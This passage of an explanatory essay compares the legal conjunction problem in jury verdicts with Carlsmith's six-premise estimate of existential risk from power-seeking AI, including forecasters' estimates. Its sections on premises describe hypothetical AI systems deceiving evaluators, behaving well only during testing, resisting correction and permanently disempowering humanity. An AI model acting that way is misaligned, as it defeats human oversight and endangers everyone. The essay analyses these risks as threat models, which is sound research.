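# How to score multi-step arguments for AI catastrophe when each step is uncertain

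## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A multi-step argument reaches its conclusion through several uncertain claims, or steps. Many arguments that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe have this form. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, including a permanent loss of control to AI. People disagree about how to combine judgments about the steps into a judgment about the conclusion. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps often gives a small number. Critics say this method can make almost anything look unlikely, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Legal scholars have argued over a similar difficulty since the 1970s, because a plaintiff in a civil trial also has to establish several uncertain claims.

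### Two arguments that come to 21.6 percent

Suppose a woman sues a driver after a car accident. She must show that the driver was negligent, that she was harmed, and that the negligence caused the harm. The jurors think each claim is 60 percent likely to be true. In most civil cases, a plaintiff only needs to show that her case is more likely true than not, and each claim meets that standard. But if the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6 percent, which leaves a 78.4 percent chance that at least one is false.

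Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, found no clear consensus among scholars of evidence on whether she has won. Some would give her the verdict because she proved each part of her case, and others would refuse it because the case as a whole is improbable. This puzzle is usually called the conjunction problem. A conjunction is several claims joined by "and".

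An argument about AI can have the same shape. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, picture humanity as protected by four layers of safety, so that AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Put as steps, the argument runs:

1. Scientific obstacles do not stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity does not ban the research that leads to such systems.
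3. The systems' own goals do not keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People cannot reliably detect and disable the systems that would do so.

The paper calculates the total for several imaginary forecasters. One of them, the "alignment fan", has most faith in AI systems having acceptable goals, and gives the four layers a 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chance of holding, each assuming the earlier layers have failed. The steps of the argument then have probabilities of 90, 80, 50 and 60 percent, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 is again 0.216. These totals are illustrations and depend heavily on the inputs. A pessimist who gives every layer a 10 percent chance of holding gets about 66 percent, and an optimist who gives every layer 90 percent gets one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues use "destroyed" to cover near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, but not cases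 where AI merely holds political control, and they look ahead a few thousand years.

On one reading of the law, a plaintiff whose claim has a 21.6 percent chance of being true should lose the lawsuit, but most people would be alarmed by the same chance that AI will destroy humanity.

### Conditional probability, independence and the product rule

Probability in these debates usually means degree of belief, or how confident a person should be in a claim given the evidence. A degree of belief can fall between 0 and 1 even when the facts are settled, because the evidence about them may be incomplete. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of attempts to analyze trials with probability theory, gives this as the standard reply to the objection that a driver either was negligent or was not, so only 0 and 1 can be correct. Degrees of belief also suit events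 that would happen only once, such as the arrival of extremely powerful AI, for which nobody can collect frequencies. Some legal scholars complain that such numbers are arbitrary. Defenders answer that a degree of belief should reflect a conscientious assessment of the evidence, including frequencies where they exist, and that someone who cannot settle on one number can give a range.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The usual notation for the probability of B given A is P(B|A). Schwartz and Sober use rain and umbrellas to explain the idea, and a few invented numbers make it concrete. Say it rains on 30 days out of 100. A person who follows the weather forecast carries an umbrella on 27 of the 30 rainy days and on 7 of the 70 dry ones. The probability of an umbrella given rain is 27/30, or 90 percent, although the probability of an umbrella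 on a day picked at random is only 34 percent. To find how often rain and umbrella come together, one uses the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

This gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which matches the count of 27 days in 100. Multiplying the two overall figures would give 0.3 × 0.34, or about 10 percent, and miss most of those 27 days.

Two claims are probabilistically independent when learning that one is true does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B|A) equals P(B). Only then can one multiply P(A) by P(B) to get the probability that both are true. Claims can be logically independent without being independent in this sense. Rain and umbrellas can each occur with or without the other, but rain still makes an umbrella much more likely. Schwartz and Sober suspect that some legal scholars have confused the two senses and so treated the parts of a lawsuit as unrelated.

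Independence is a better approximation for some claims than for others. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, presents the plaintiff's puzzle with different issues, including whether she has a good excuse for apparently suing too late. Her excuse has little to do with how the defendant drove, so multiplying the probabilities of those two issues introduces little error. The error can be larger for negligence and causation, because careless driving is more likely to injure someone than careful driving.

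Knowing that three claims are each 60 percent likely therefore does not determine the probability that all three are true. If they are always true together, that probability is also 60 percent; if they tend to exclude one another, it can fall as low as zero. Suppose that harm is 90 percent likely given negligence, and causation is 90 percent likely given both. Each claim can still be 60 percent likely on its own, but the plaintiff's case now has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 48.6 percent. This is just short of an even chance, compared with about one in five under the assumption of independence.

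Assuming independence without grounds has done damage in real trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a British case from around 2000 in which prosecutors charged Sally Clark with murdering her two infant sons, who had each died within a few weeks of birth. The pediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. Squaring assumes the deaths were independent, but genes or surroundings shared by the brothers could make the chance of a second death, given a first, much higher than 1 in 8,543. The court convicted Clark, and judges reversed the conviction on appeal. In an earlier Los Angeles robbery case, a prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the separate probabilities of several features of a couple, including the man's beard and his mustache, to reach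 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California threw out that conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards may well be more likely to have mustaches.

The product rule extends to any number of steps. For three it reads

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and the result, the product of the steps, is the probability that all of them are true. Cappelen and colleagues offer a picture of the calculation in which humanity's fate rests on four weighted coins. Heads on the first coin saves everyone. Tails means flipping the second, and so on, and humanity is lost only if all four land tails. The number that belongs to the fourth coin is its chance of landing tails once the other three already have.

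Writers on AI do not always state their steps in this conditional form. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) states all six of its premises conditionally, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates them as unconditional claims. Thorstad's aim is to dispute the reasons given for two of the premises, and the shorter form is enough for that. But a reader who put a probability on each restated premise and multiplied them would repeat Meadow's mistake, unless the premises happened to be independent.

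### Elements, standards of proof and verdicts

An element is one of the facts that a plaintiff or prosecutor must prove. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, lists three: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it. The plaintiff must prove all three. She loses if she has no evidence for one of them, according to the Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Jury Instructions*. The number of elements depends partly on drafting. Lawyers commonly divide negligence into duty, breach, causation and damages, and Schwartz and Sober point out that the same claim can go to a jury in two, three or four parts on the same evidence.

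A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a court to accept a claim. Most civil cases in the United States require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means "50 percent plus" according to a court glossary reprinted in Public.Law's *standard of proof*. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a few civil matters, such as committing someone to a hospital against their will, require "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts disagree on what reasonable doubt means, and some have declined to define it. A minority of legal scholars favor using probability theory, and they suggest a threshold of about 0.9 or 0.95 for criminal guilt and 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence. The choice of standard can decide a case. O.J. Simpson was acquitted of murder in a criminal trial in 1995, but the victim's family later won a civil suit over the same death.

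*Jury Voting Paradoxes*, a law review article, distinguishes general verdicts, in which the jury says who won, from special verdicts, in which the jury reports its findings of fact and the judge applies the law to them. A general verdict for the plaintiff does not show whether the jurors checked the elements one at a time or asked whether her whole story was probably true. A special verdict form may itself lead jurors to consider the elements one at a time.

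### Probable, proved, and worth acting on

The US Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* defines an acquittal as a judgment that the prosecution has not proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. On the usual understanding of that standard, a jury that thought a defendant 80 percent likely to be guilty should acquit. People arguing about AI catastrophe often confuse how probable an outcome is with whether someone has proved it. A reader may be right that the four-step argument above is unproved and still face a 21.6 percent chance of disaster.

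A claim can also be more likely than not without being proven. In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid to get in. A spectator picked at random is then 50.1 percent likely to be a gatecrasher, yet it would be very odd if the organizers could win a lawsuit against that spectator using only the attendance figures. A few philosophers think this intuition is a prejudice against statistics, but most think it suggests that proof needs something besides a high enough probability.

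In court, the rules place the burden of proof on the plaintiff or the prosecutor. No such rule governs the debate over AI, and Cappelen and colleagues say openly that they list the ways humanity might survive in order to shift the burden onto those who doubt the danger. Shifting the burden changes who has to persuade whom, but it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

A third question is whether to act, and the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Under a simple formula from the legal literature, a court should convict when the odds of guilt are greater than the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 90 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, it is 50 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a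 precaution against catastrophe. Suppose the precaution would work, and that going without it when it was needed would be twenty times as bad as taking it needlessly. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 21 (just under 5 percent). A forecast of 21.6 percent is far above that threshold, although it is well below every standard of proof.

Trials link these questions by design, because once the plaintiff meets the standard, the court gives judgment against the defendant. No comparable rule connects a finding about AI risk to a decision about AI policy. Carlsmith estimates the risk numerically but describes what to do about it as "a further question".

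### Four ways of scoring

The rival methods for scoring a multi-step argument come down to these:

- Pass every step: accept the conclusion if each step, considered separately, meets the standard.
- Multiply: take the probability of the first step, multiply it by that of each later step given the earlier ones, and compare the result with the standard.
- Judge the whole: estimate the probability of the complete claim directly, in the light of all the evidence.
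- Compare with a rival account: accept the conclusion if the account behind it explains the evidence better than the competing account does.

A person whose estimates were perfectly consistent would get the same number by multiplying the probabilities they give each step as by judging the whole argument directly. Whether real people's estimates agree in this way is an empirical question.

Checking each step separately and multiplying the probabilities can give different verdicts, and a small change in one step can reverse the first verdict while barely changing the product. The plaintiff with three independent elements at 60 percent wins if each element only has to be more likely than not, but loses if the jury multiplies them, because the product is 21.6 percent. The alignment fan's argument has the same product, but it also fails the step-by-step test because its third step is at exactly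 50 percent, which is not more likely than not. If that step is raised to 51 percent, the argument passes at every step, while the product rises only to 22.0 percent.

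## What multiplying the steps measures: Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how seriously to take the risk from AI. He set out the argument for catastrophe in six steps, which he calls premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities together. In April 2021, this gave about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true.

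### The systems the argument is about

Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, meaning systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It plans if it makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. It is strategically aware if that model represents reasonably well the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, such as what would happen if humans tried to turn the system off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. These conditions are weaker than "human-level AI", which makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the later ones harder, and Carlsmith warns that some systems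 meeting them might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith worries that such systems might seek power in ways nobody intended because something is wrong with their objectives. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), he compares an employee who gives a poor presentation, which is a failure of competence, with one who finds a clever way to steal the company's money, which is a failure of alignment. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek it and to resist correction. This differs from contamination after a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

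### From 65 percent to 5 percent

The first premise is that it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith gave this a 65 percent probability, based mainly on his subjective forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He invited readers with different forecasts to substitute their own.

If the systems are feasible, he thought it 80 percent likely that there would be strong incentives to build them, mainly because planning and a broad understanding of the world are useful for many jobs. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables. Most of the remaining 20 percent is the chance that collections of specialized systems could do the work instead.

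The alignment premise is that it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they actually meet, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. One reason to believe it is that developers have to train on stand-ins for what they want, so a system rewarded for human approval may learn to deceive the people who give it. Another is that selecting for good performance does not guarantee that a system will pursue what its designers selected for. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans use condoms. Carlsmith still put the premise at only 40 percent, because developers can also limit what a system can do and what situations it faces, and he expected testing to catch many problems unless the system was hiding them.

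Carlsmith gives 65 percent to premise four, that deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Given the first three premises, he expected less careful developers to use risky systems and pressure others to follow. His main reason for doubt was that smaller failures might come first and provoke a response.

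The fifth premise is that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gave it 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage is far less severe than everyone losing control, and people would fight back with their own AI systems. The last premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95 percent and said he had not thought about it very much.

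Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the product rule applies directly:

| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65.0% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than attractive misalignment | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
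| 5. Nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Subtracting each product from the one above it shows how the other 95 percent is divided among the premises. In 35 cases out of 100, APS systems do not become feasible in time. In 13 more they are feasible but nobody has a strong reason to build them, and in 31 alignment is not so much harder. Failures cause less than a trillion dollars in damage in about 7 cases, and people keep control in about 8. Disempowerment happens but is not a catastrophe in only 0.3. Feasibility and alignment together make up 66 of the 95 points, although feasibility gets some of its share because it comes first, and a case that would have failed at several premises counts only against the earliest.

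Carlsmith describes the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between roughly 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives 4.6 percent. That version drops the incentives premise, so it covers every case the longer one does and some others, and its total should be at least the longer version's 5.1 percent. The discrepancy is small (both figures round to 5), but it gives an idea of how much precision to expect. The agreement between the versions is not much of a check either, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and deliberately made the numbers consistent.

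### A lower bound

The product is the probability that all six premises are true. The probability of catastrophe has a second part:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all six premises true) + P(catastrophe and at least one premise false)

The second term cannot be negative, so the first is a lower bound on the total. Carlsmith says this and gives examples of cases the second term covers. Someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A developer might release one by accident, even though it did not look attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases, which brings the total to 6 or 7 percent, and he calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

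Even the adjusted figure covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. It leaves out people using AI to seize power and misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power. The 5 percent estimate is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from AI.

The bound still depends on the step probabilities. Someone who overestimates every step can easily get a product higher than the evidence supports for all routes combined. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 percent, which he later revised to about 4. Shah attributed the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, and called it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

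### Where the forecasters disagreed

Twelve reviewers commented on the report, and most gave a probability for each premise. Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), later put nearly the same questions to its own panel. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows these medians alongside the answers of the ten reviewers who followed the six-premise format. All figures are percentages. The overall estimates are the forecasters' own and need not equal the product of their premise probabilities.

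| Forecaster | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
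| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

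Nate Soares combined several of the premises and reached an estimate above 77 percent. He and Lifland also objected to framing the argument as a chain of things that must all go wrong.

The reviewers' totals run from about one in five million to more than three in four. Thorstad's total is the lowest, mainly because he gave alignment difficulty 0.1 percent, 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, and disempowerment 0.5 percent, 80 times lower. Among the other nine reviewers, the incentives and catastrophe premises add least to the spread in totals, since answers on each differ by less than a factor of two. The extreme answers on feasibility and on trillion-dollar damage come from one reviewer each, while answers on alignment and disempowerment are more evenly spread.

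In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel splits the alignment premise further. The case for it assumes that developers will struggle to give a system roughly the right objectives, and that most wrong objectives would favor seizing power. Garfinkel was skeptical of the second claim as stated, and thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that do not seek power. Researchers can investigate this disagreement, which would have been hard to find by comparing 0.4 percent with 5 percent.

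The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, and their combined probability for those three is 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. They were far more optimistic about the last three, with a combined probability about fifty times lower than his. The biggest gap on a single premise is over disempowerment, which they put at 5 percent and he put at 40. Carlsmith regards the final premise as largely a question of ethics, which is one of his reasons for not deferring to forecasters about it. But without that premise the superforecasters' total is still 0.5 percent and Carlsmith's 5.4 percent, so most of the dispute is about what would happen.

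Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six premises gives 0.2 percent, but their median for all six together was 1 percent. They could all still have been consistent, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual products, particularly if people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others. They also gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070, and a 6 percent chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 by escaping human control. Those answers imply roughly 2.4 percent, more than twice their 1 percent median for the six premises. The later deadline explains some of the difference, and the question about AGI causing a catastrophe did not require any list of premises to hold.

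Carlsmith moved only a little toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. But he said their low estimates and other outside evidence had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

### What the division into steps is for

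In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith said he hoped a detailed argument would make it easier to pin down "which claims are doing what work". For example, Wallace and the anonymous reviewer in the table both put the overall risk at 2 percent, but their estimates for the individual steps reveal a disagreement that the total hides. Wallace thought APS systems would probably not be feasible by 2070 but considered the later stages quite dangerous. The anonymous reviewer was nearly sure the systems would be feasible but expected people to prevent the serious failures. If both learned that APS systems were feasible and kept their other numbers, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17 percent and the anonymous reviewer's only to 2.5 percent.

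Dividing the argument into steps also exposes its assumptions. Someone who judges the whole scenario at once may never notice that it requires people to fail to respond after a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith defends his method on these grounds, saying that compressing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He accepts that long lists of premises have risks too. People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true when judging later ones, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. In his view, these problems do not show that another method would do better.

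Third, splitting the argument into premises helps readers decide what evidence to look for. News about the pace of AI research bears mostly on the feasibility premise, and a government's response to an accident bears mostly on the disempowerment premise. A reader with only an overall estimate of 5 percent has no guidance on how much either should change it.

### Scoring the premises again in 2026

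These estimates date from 2021 to 2023, and the feasibility premise now looks much more likely than 65 percent. AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Forecasting is part of any strategy, and it is one area where people have compared AI directly with the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that the leading models had probably caught up with top human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment (2026), in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that a fair test would give humans and AI the same questions at the same time, under the same rules and with the same information, and says no leading AI company has accepted its invitation to hold one. Parity in forecasting would not by itself satisfy the definition of advanced capability, which requires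 outperforming the best humans. But people already disagree about whether AI has matched elite forecasters, and Carlsmith's deadline is more than four decades away.

The incentives premise has largely come true as well. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes a race among developers that could lead them to build and deploy dangerous systems. A strict reader might still put the premise a few percent short of certain, because a system that doesn't fit all three parts of the APS definition could prove more competitive than one that does.

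Suppose both premises are certain and the other 2021 figures stay the same. Carlsmith's product becomes 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9 percent, and the superforecasters' product rises from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Progress in AI since 2021 has therefore done little to settle their disagreement, which was about the later premises.

Replacing the first two numbers with 100 percent isn't enough, though. Carlsmith estimated the later probabilities on the assumption that APS systems would arrive at some point before 2070, and knowing that they arrived early could change those estimates. One reason he gave for hope about alignment was that "50 years is a long time to make progress". If the systems arrive decades early, researchers have had less time to learn how to control them, and there are more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. Anyone rescoring the argument has to re-estimate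 the remaining premises for the systems, companies and safety methods that now exist.

The alignment premise calls for evidence on whether developers can make useful systems that do not seek power, and how often their tests miss the ones that do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) translates Carlsmith's premises into related claims, some of which are easier to check. One is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that can tell the difference could behave well only while developers are testing it. For the premise about trillion-dollar damage, the most useful evidence would be the record of smaller failures and how companies and governments responded. Disempowerment depends on how well human defenses, including other AI systems, would hold up against a large-scale attempt to take control, and no past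 event closely resembles one. The last premise is partly a judgment about what makes a future good, so experiments cannot settle it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10 percent, but he has not published new figures for the six premises. Raising the feasibility and incentives premises to 100 percent would have brought the product only to 9.9 percent, so he must have raised his probability for a later premise or given more weight to routes outside the list.

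Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) partly explains his growing concern. He had long accepted the argument intellectually without feeling that the danger was real, and had treated that lack of feeling as evidence against the argument. He came to give the feeling's absence less weight, partly because people often fail to feel that things they know are coming, such as their own deaths, are real. The essay also says that someone with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50 percent likely that their probability for a claim will later double. A predictable rise can still be reasonable within that limit. On his 2021 numbers, Carlsmith had a 52 percent chance of learning that the first two premises were true, which would raise his estimate from 5.1 to 9.9 percent, just short of double. In the other 48 percent of cases, this part of the risk would fall to zero, so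 the average would stay at 5.1 percent.

His most recent estimate, in the 2025 essay, is a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and says this made him more pessimistic. The plan depends either on being lucky enough that controlling such systems doesn't require rapid scientific advances, or on getting less capable AI systems to solve the problem before people have much experience of how far to trust their work. He gives no deadline for the new estimate and does not limit it to the six premises, so it cannot be compared directly with his 2021 estimate of 5 percent.

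## Each element or the whole claim: the dispute in the law of proof

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises to estimate how probable his conclusion was. Jurors have to return a verdict, and whether they should multiply probabilities depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. Scholars of evidence attribute two rules to American courts. Under the "each element" condition, a plaintiff wins if and only if every element of her claim, considered separately, meets the standard of proof. Under the "whole claim" condition, she wins if and only if the claim as a whole meets the standard. Either rule is workable alone, but a court that followed both would sometimes have to rule both for and against the same plaintiff.

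### Where the two conditions conflict

The plaintiff with three independent elements, each 60 percent likely, meets the each-element condition but fails the whole-claim condition. The same is true of a plaintiff with only two such elements, negligence and causation, whose claim is 36 percent likely. If a whole claim is more likely than not, however, each of its elements must be too, because the claim cannot be more likely than any one of them.

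Schwartz and Sober use the term "probability gap" for the space between the two conditions, where a claim passes element by element but fails as a whole. For independent elements of equal strength, the gap widens quickly as the number of elements grows:

| Number of elements | Whole claim, if each element is at 50% | Level each element must reach for the whole claim to be at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 71% |
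| 3 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 93% |

If a claim has four independent elements, each just over 50 percent likely, a plaintiff could meet the standard of proof on every element even though the whole claim is only about 6 percent likely to be true. Criminal trials have the same problem, though their standard is higher. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt means 90 percent, a charge with two independent elements, each proved to exactly that level, is 81 percent likely to be true.

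The legal scholar Laurence Tribe seems to have been the first to describe the problem, in 1971, but the long argument over it began with L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Cohen thought it was hard enough for a plaintiff to prove every element, and unfair to demand that the whole claim pass as well. He took this and other puzzles as evidence that ordinary probability theory, which he called "Pascalian", does not apply to trials, because it deals with how often repeatable events occur, while courts investigate events that happened once. He proposed replacing the Pascalian theory with a "Baconian" theory of probability.

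Cohen's replacement for ordinary probability never won general acceptance. Allen and Lively (2004) object in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases* that mistakes about separate elements accumulate in his system just as they do under ordinary probability. His criticism of probability theory had more influence, and many scholars of evidence still think the theory has no place in an account of trials. But his point about unique events does not apply if probabilities are degrees of belief.

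### Necessary but not sufficient

In a short 1986 essay, the legal scholar Dale Nance pointed out that the conflict depends on assuming that a plaintiff who proves each element must win, which neither logic nor probability theory requires. Schwartz and Sober developed his point into a full solution. As scholars usually state it, the each element condition makes proof of the elements both necessary and sufficient for the plaintiff to win. If such proof is only necessary, the contradiction disappears. A plaintiff with two independent elements at 60 percent has met a necessary condition, but she still loses because her whole claim is only 36 percent probable.

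Listing the elements still serves two purposes. First, it lets jurors check whether the plaintiff's story, even if they believe all of it, amounts to negligence. Second, it lets them apply a test that Schwartz and Sober call an "entailment check". One statement entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is. For example, "he arrived at the airport on time" entails "he arrived at the airport", so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Similarly, a story of liability entails each element. If jurors think causation is only 45 percent likely, the whole story is at most 45 percent likely, and they can reject the claim without multiplying any probabilities. If every element passes, they still have to ask whether the whole story is more likely than not.

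Some readers will feel, as Cohen did, that this is too hard on plaintiffs, because a four-element claim would need elements averaging about 84 percent. Schwartz and Sober reply that this objection rests on a mathematical mistake. Redrafting a claim in four parts instead of two leaves the evidence unchanged, so a claim that was 60 percent likely stays 60 percent likely. The four probabilities that multiply to 60 percent are higher than the two were only because each covers a smaller part of the same story. A new element makes the plaintiff's task harder only if it requires her to prove a new fact.

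Nance's point removes the contradiction from the theory. Whether it describes the law depends on what judges tell juries.

### What judges tell juries

Schwartz and Sober examined the pattern jury instructions they could readily find online. These are model texts that judges use or adapt, although they do not bind trial courts everywhere. The survey covered 55 jurisdictions: 46 states, the District of Columbia and eight federal circuits. Some had only civil or only criminal instructions available, which left 47 civil sets and 45 criminal ones. For each set, they read the general instruction on the burden of proof together with a sample of instructions for particular claims or crimes, because a gap in one can be filled by the other. They sorted the results into six patterns:

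| What the instructions tell jurors | Conflict? | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burden applies to the whole claim, but proof of each element requires a verdict for the claimant | Yes | 1 | 9 |
| Proof of each element requires a verdict for the claimant, with no mention of the whole claim | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| The burden applies to the whole claim, and the claimant must also prove the elements | No | 18 | 21 |
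| The claimant must prove "all" the elements, in wording that suggests all together | No | 5 | 4 |
| The claimant must prove each element, but doing so does not require a verdict in her favor | No | 9 | 1 |
| The claim is described as a whole, without separate tests for its elements | No | 4 | 4 |

By this count, 28 percent of the sets create the conjunction problem (11 of 47 civil sets and 15 of 45 criminal sets). Another 63 percent are consistent with the entailment check, and the remaining 9 percent treat the claim as a whole.

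Only the District of Columbia's civil instructions create the conflict openly. Its judges tell jurors that a party has the burden of proving her claim, and then that they must find for a negligence plaintiff who proves each of three elements. In the other ten civil sets, which include those of Illinois, Texas and Washington, jurors learn that proof of each element is enough and hear nothing about the whole claim. Schwartz and Sober count these ten sets too, because jurors who followed them literally could find for a plaintiff whose claim was improbable. Many scholars also believe that jurors consider the whole claim even when no one tells them to, and such jurors would face the same conflict as jurors in the District.

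The totals depend on how one reads "each," "every" and "all." Schwartz and Sober took the first two to mean each element separately, and "all" to mean the elements together. The survey's *Appendix* (2017) quotes the instructions, so readers can test that choice. All five civil sets in the "all together" group direct a verdict for a plaintiff who proves the elements. If jurors would check those elements one at a time, the five also create the conflict, and the civil count rises from 11 to 16 of 47. Other classifications may overstate the problem. The wording quoted for criminal trials in New York and Pennsylvania requires proof of every element but does not direct a conviction once they are all proved, yet the survey counts both states as creating the conflict.

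Allen and Lively had earlier reached a much stronger conclusion: they found no instruction that could plausibly be read as requiring the probability of all the elements together. Much of their argument rests on sentences directing jurors to find for the defendant if the plaintiff fails to prove "any" essential element. Those sentences show only that each element is necessary, which Nance accepts. A federal instruction on fraud is better evidence for their view. Under it, jurors who find each of six elements established should return a verdict for the plaintiff. Instructions of that kind make proof of each element sufficient. The law therefore varies from place to place, and no general claim about whether American courts multiply the elements' probabilities is true everywhere.

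A special verdict form can bring the each-element condition back into a trial whose spoken instructions avoided it. On a typical form for negligence, jurors answer whether the defendant was negligent, whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, and how much the damages are. Jurors who were 60 percent sure of negligence and 60 percent sure of causation would write "yes" twice. They would then have no straightforward way to find for the defendant, although they could enter zero for the damages. Criminal courts almost never use special verdicts, and federal civil courts have never used them widely.

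### Elements that support one another

Second, Schwartz and Sober argue that the usual examples exaggerate the gap, because scholars treat the elements of a claim as independent to keep the arithmetic simple, although most are not.

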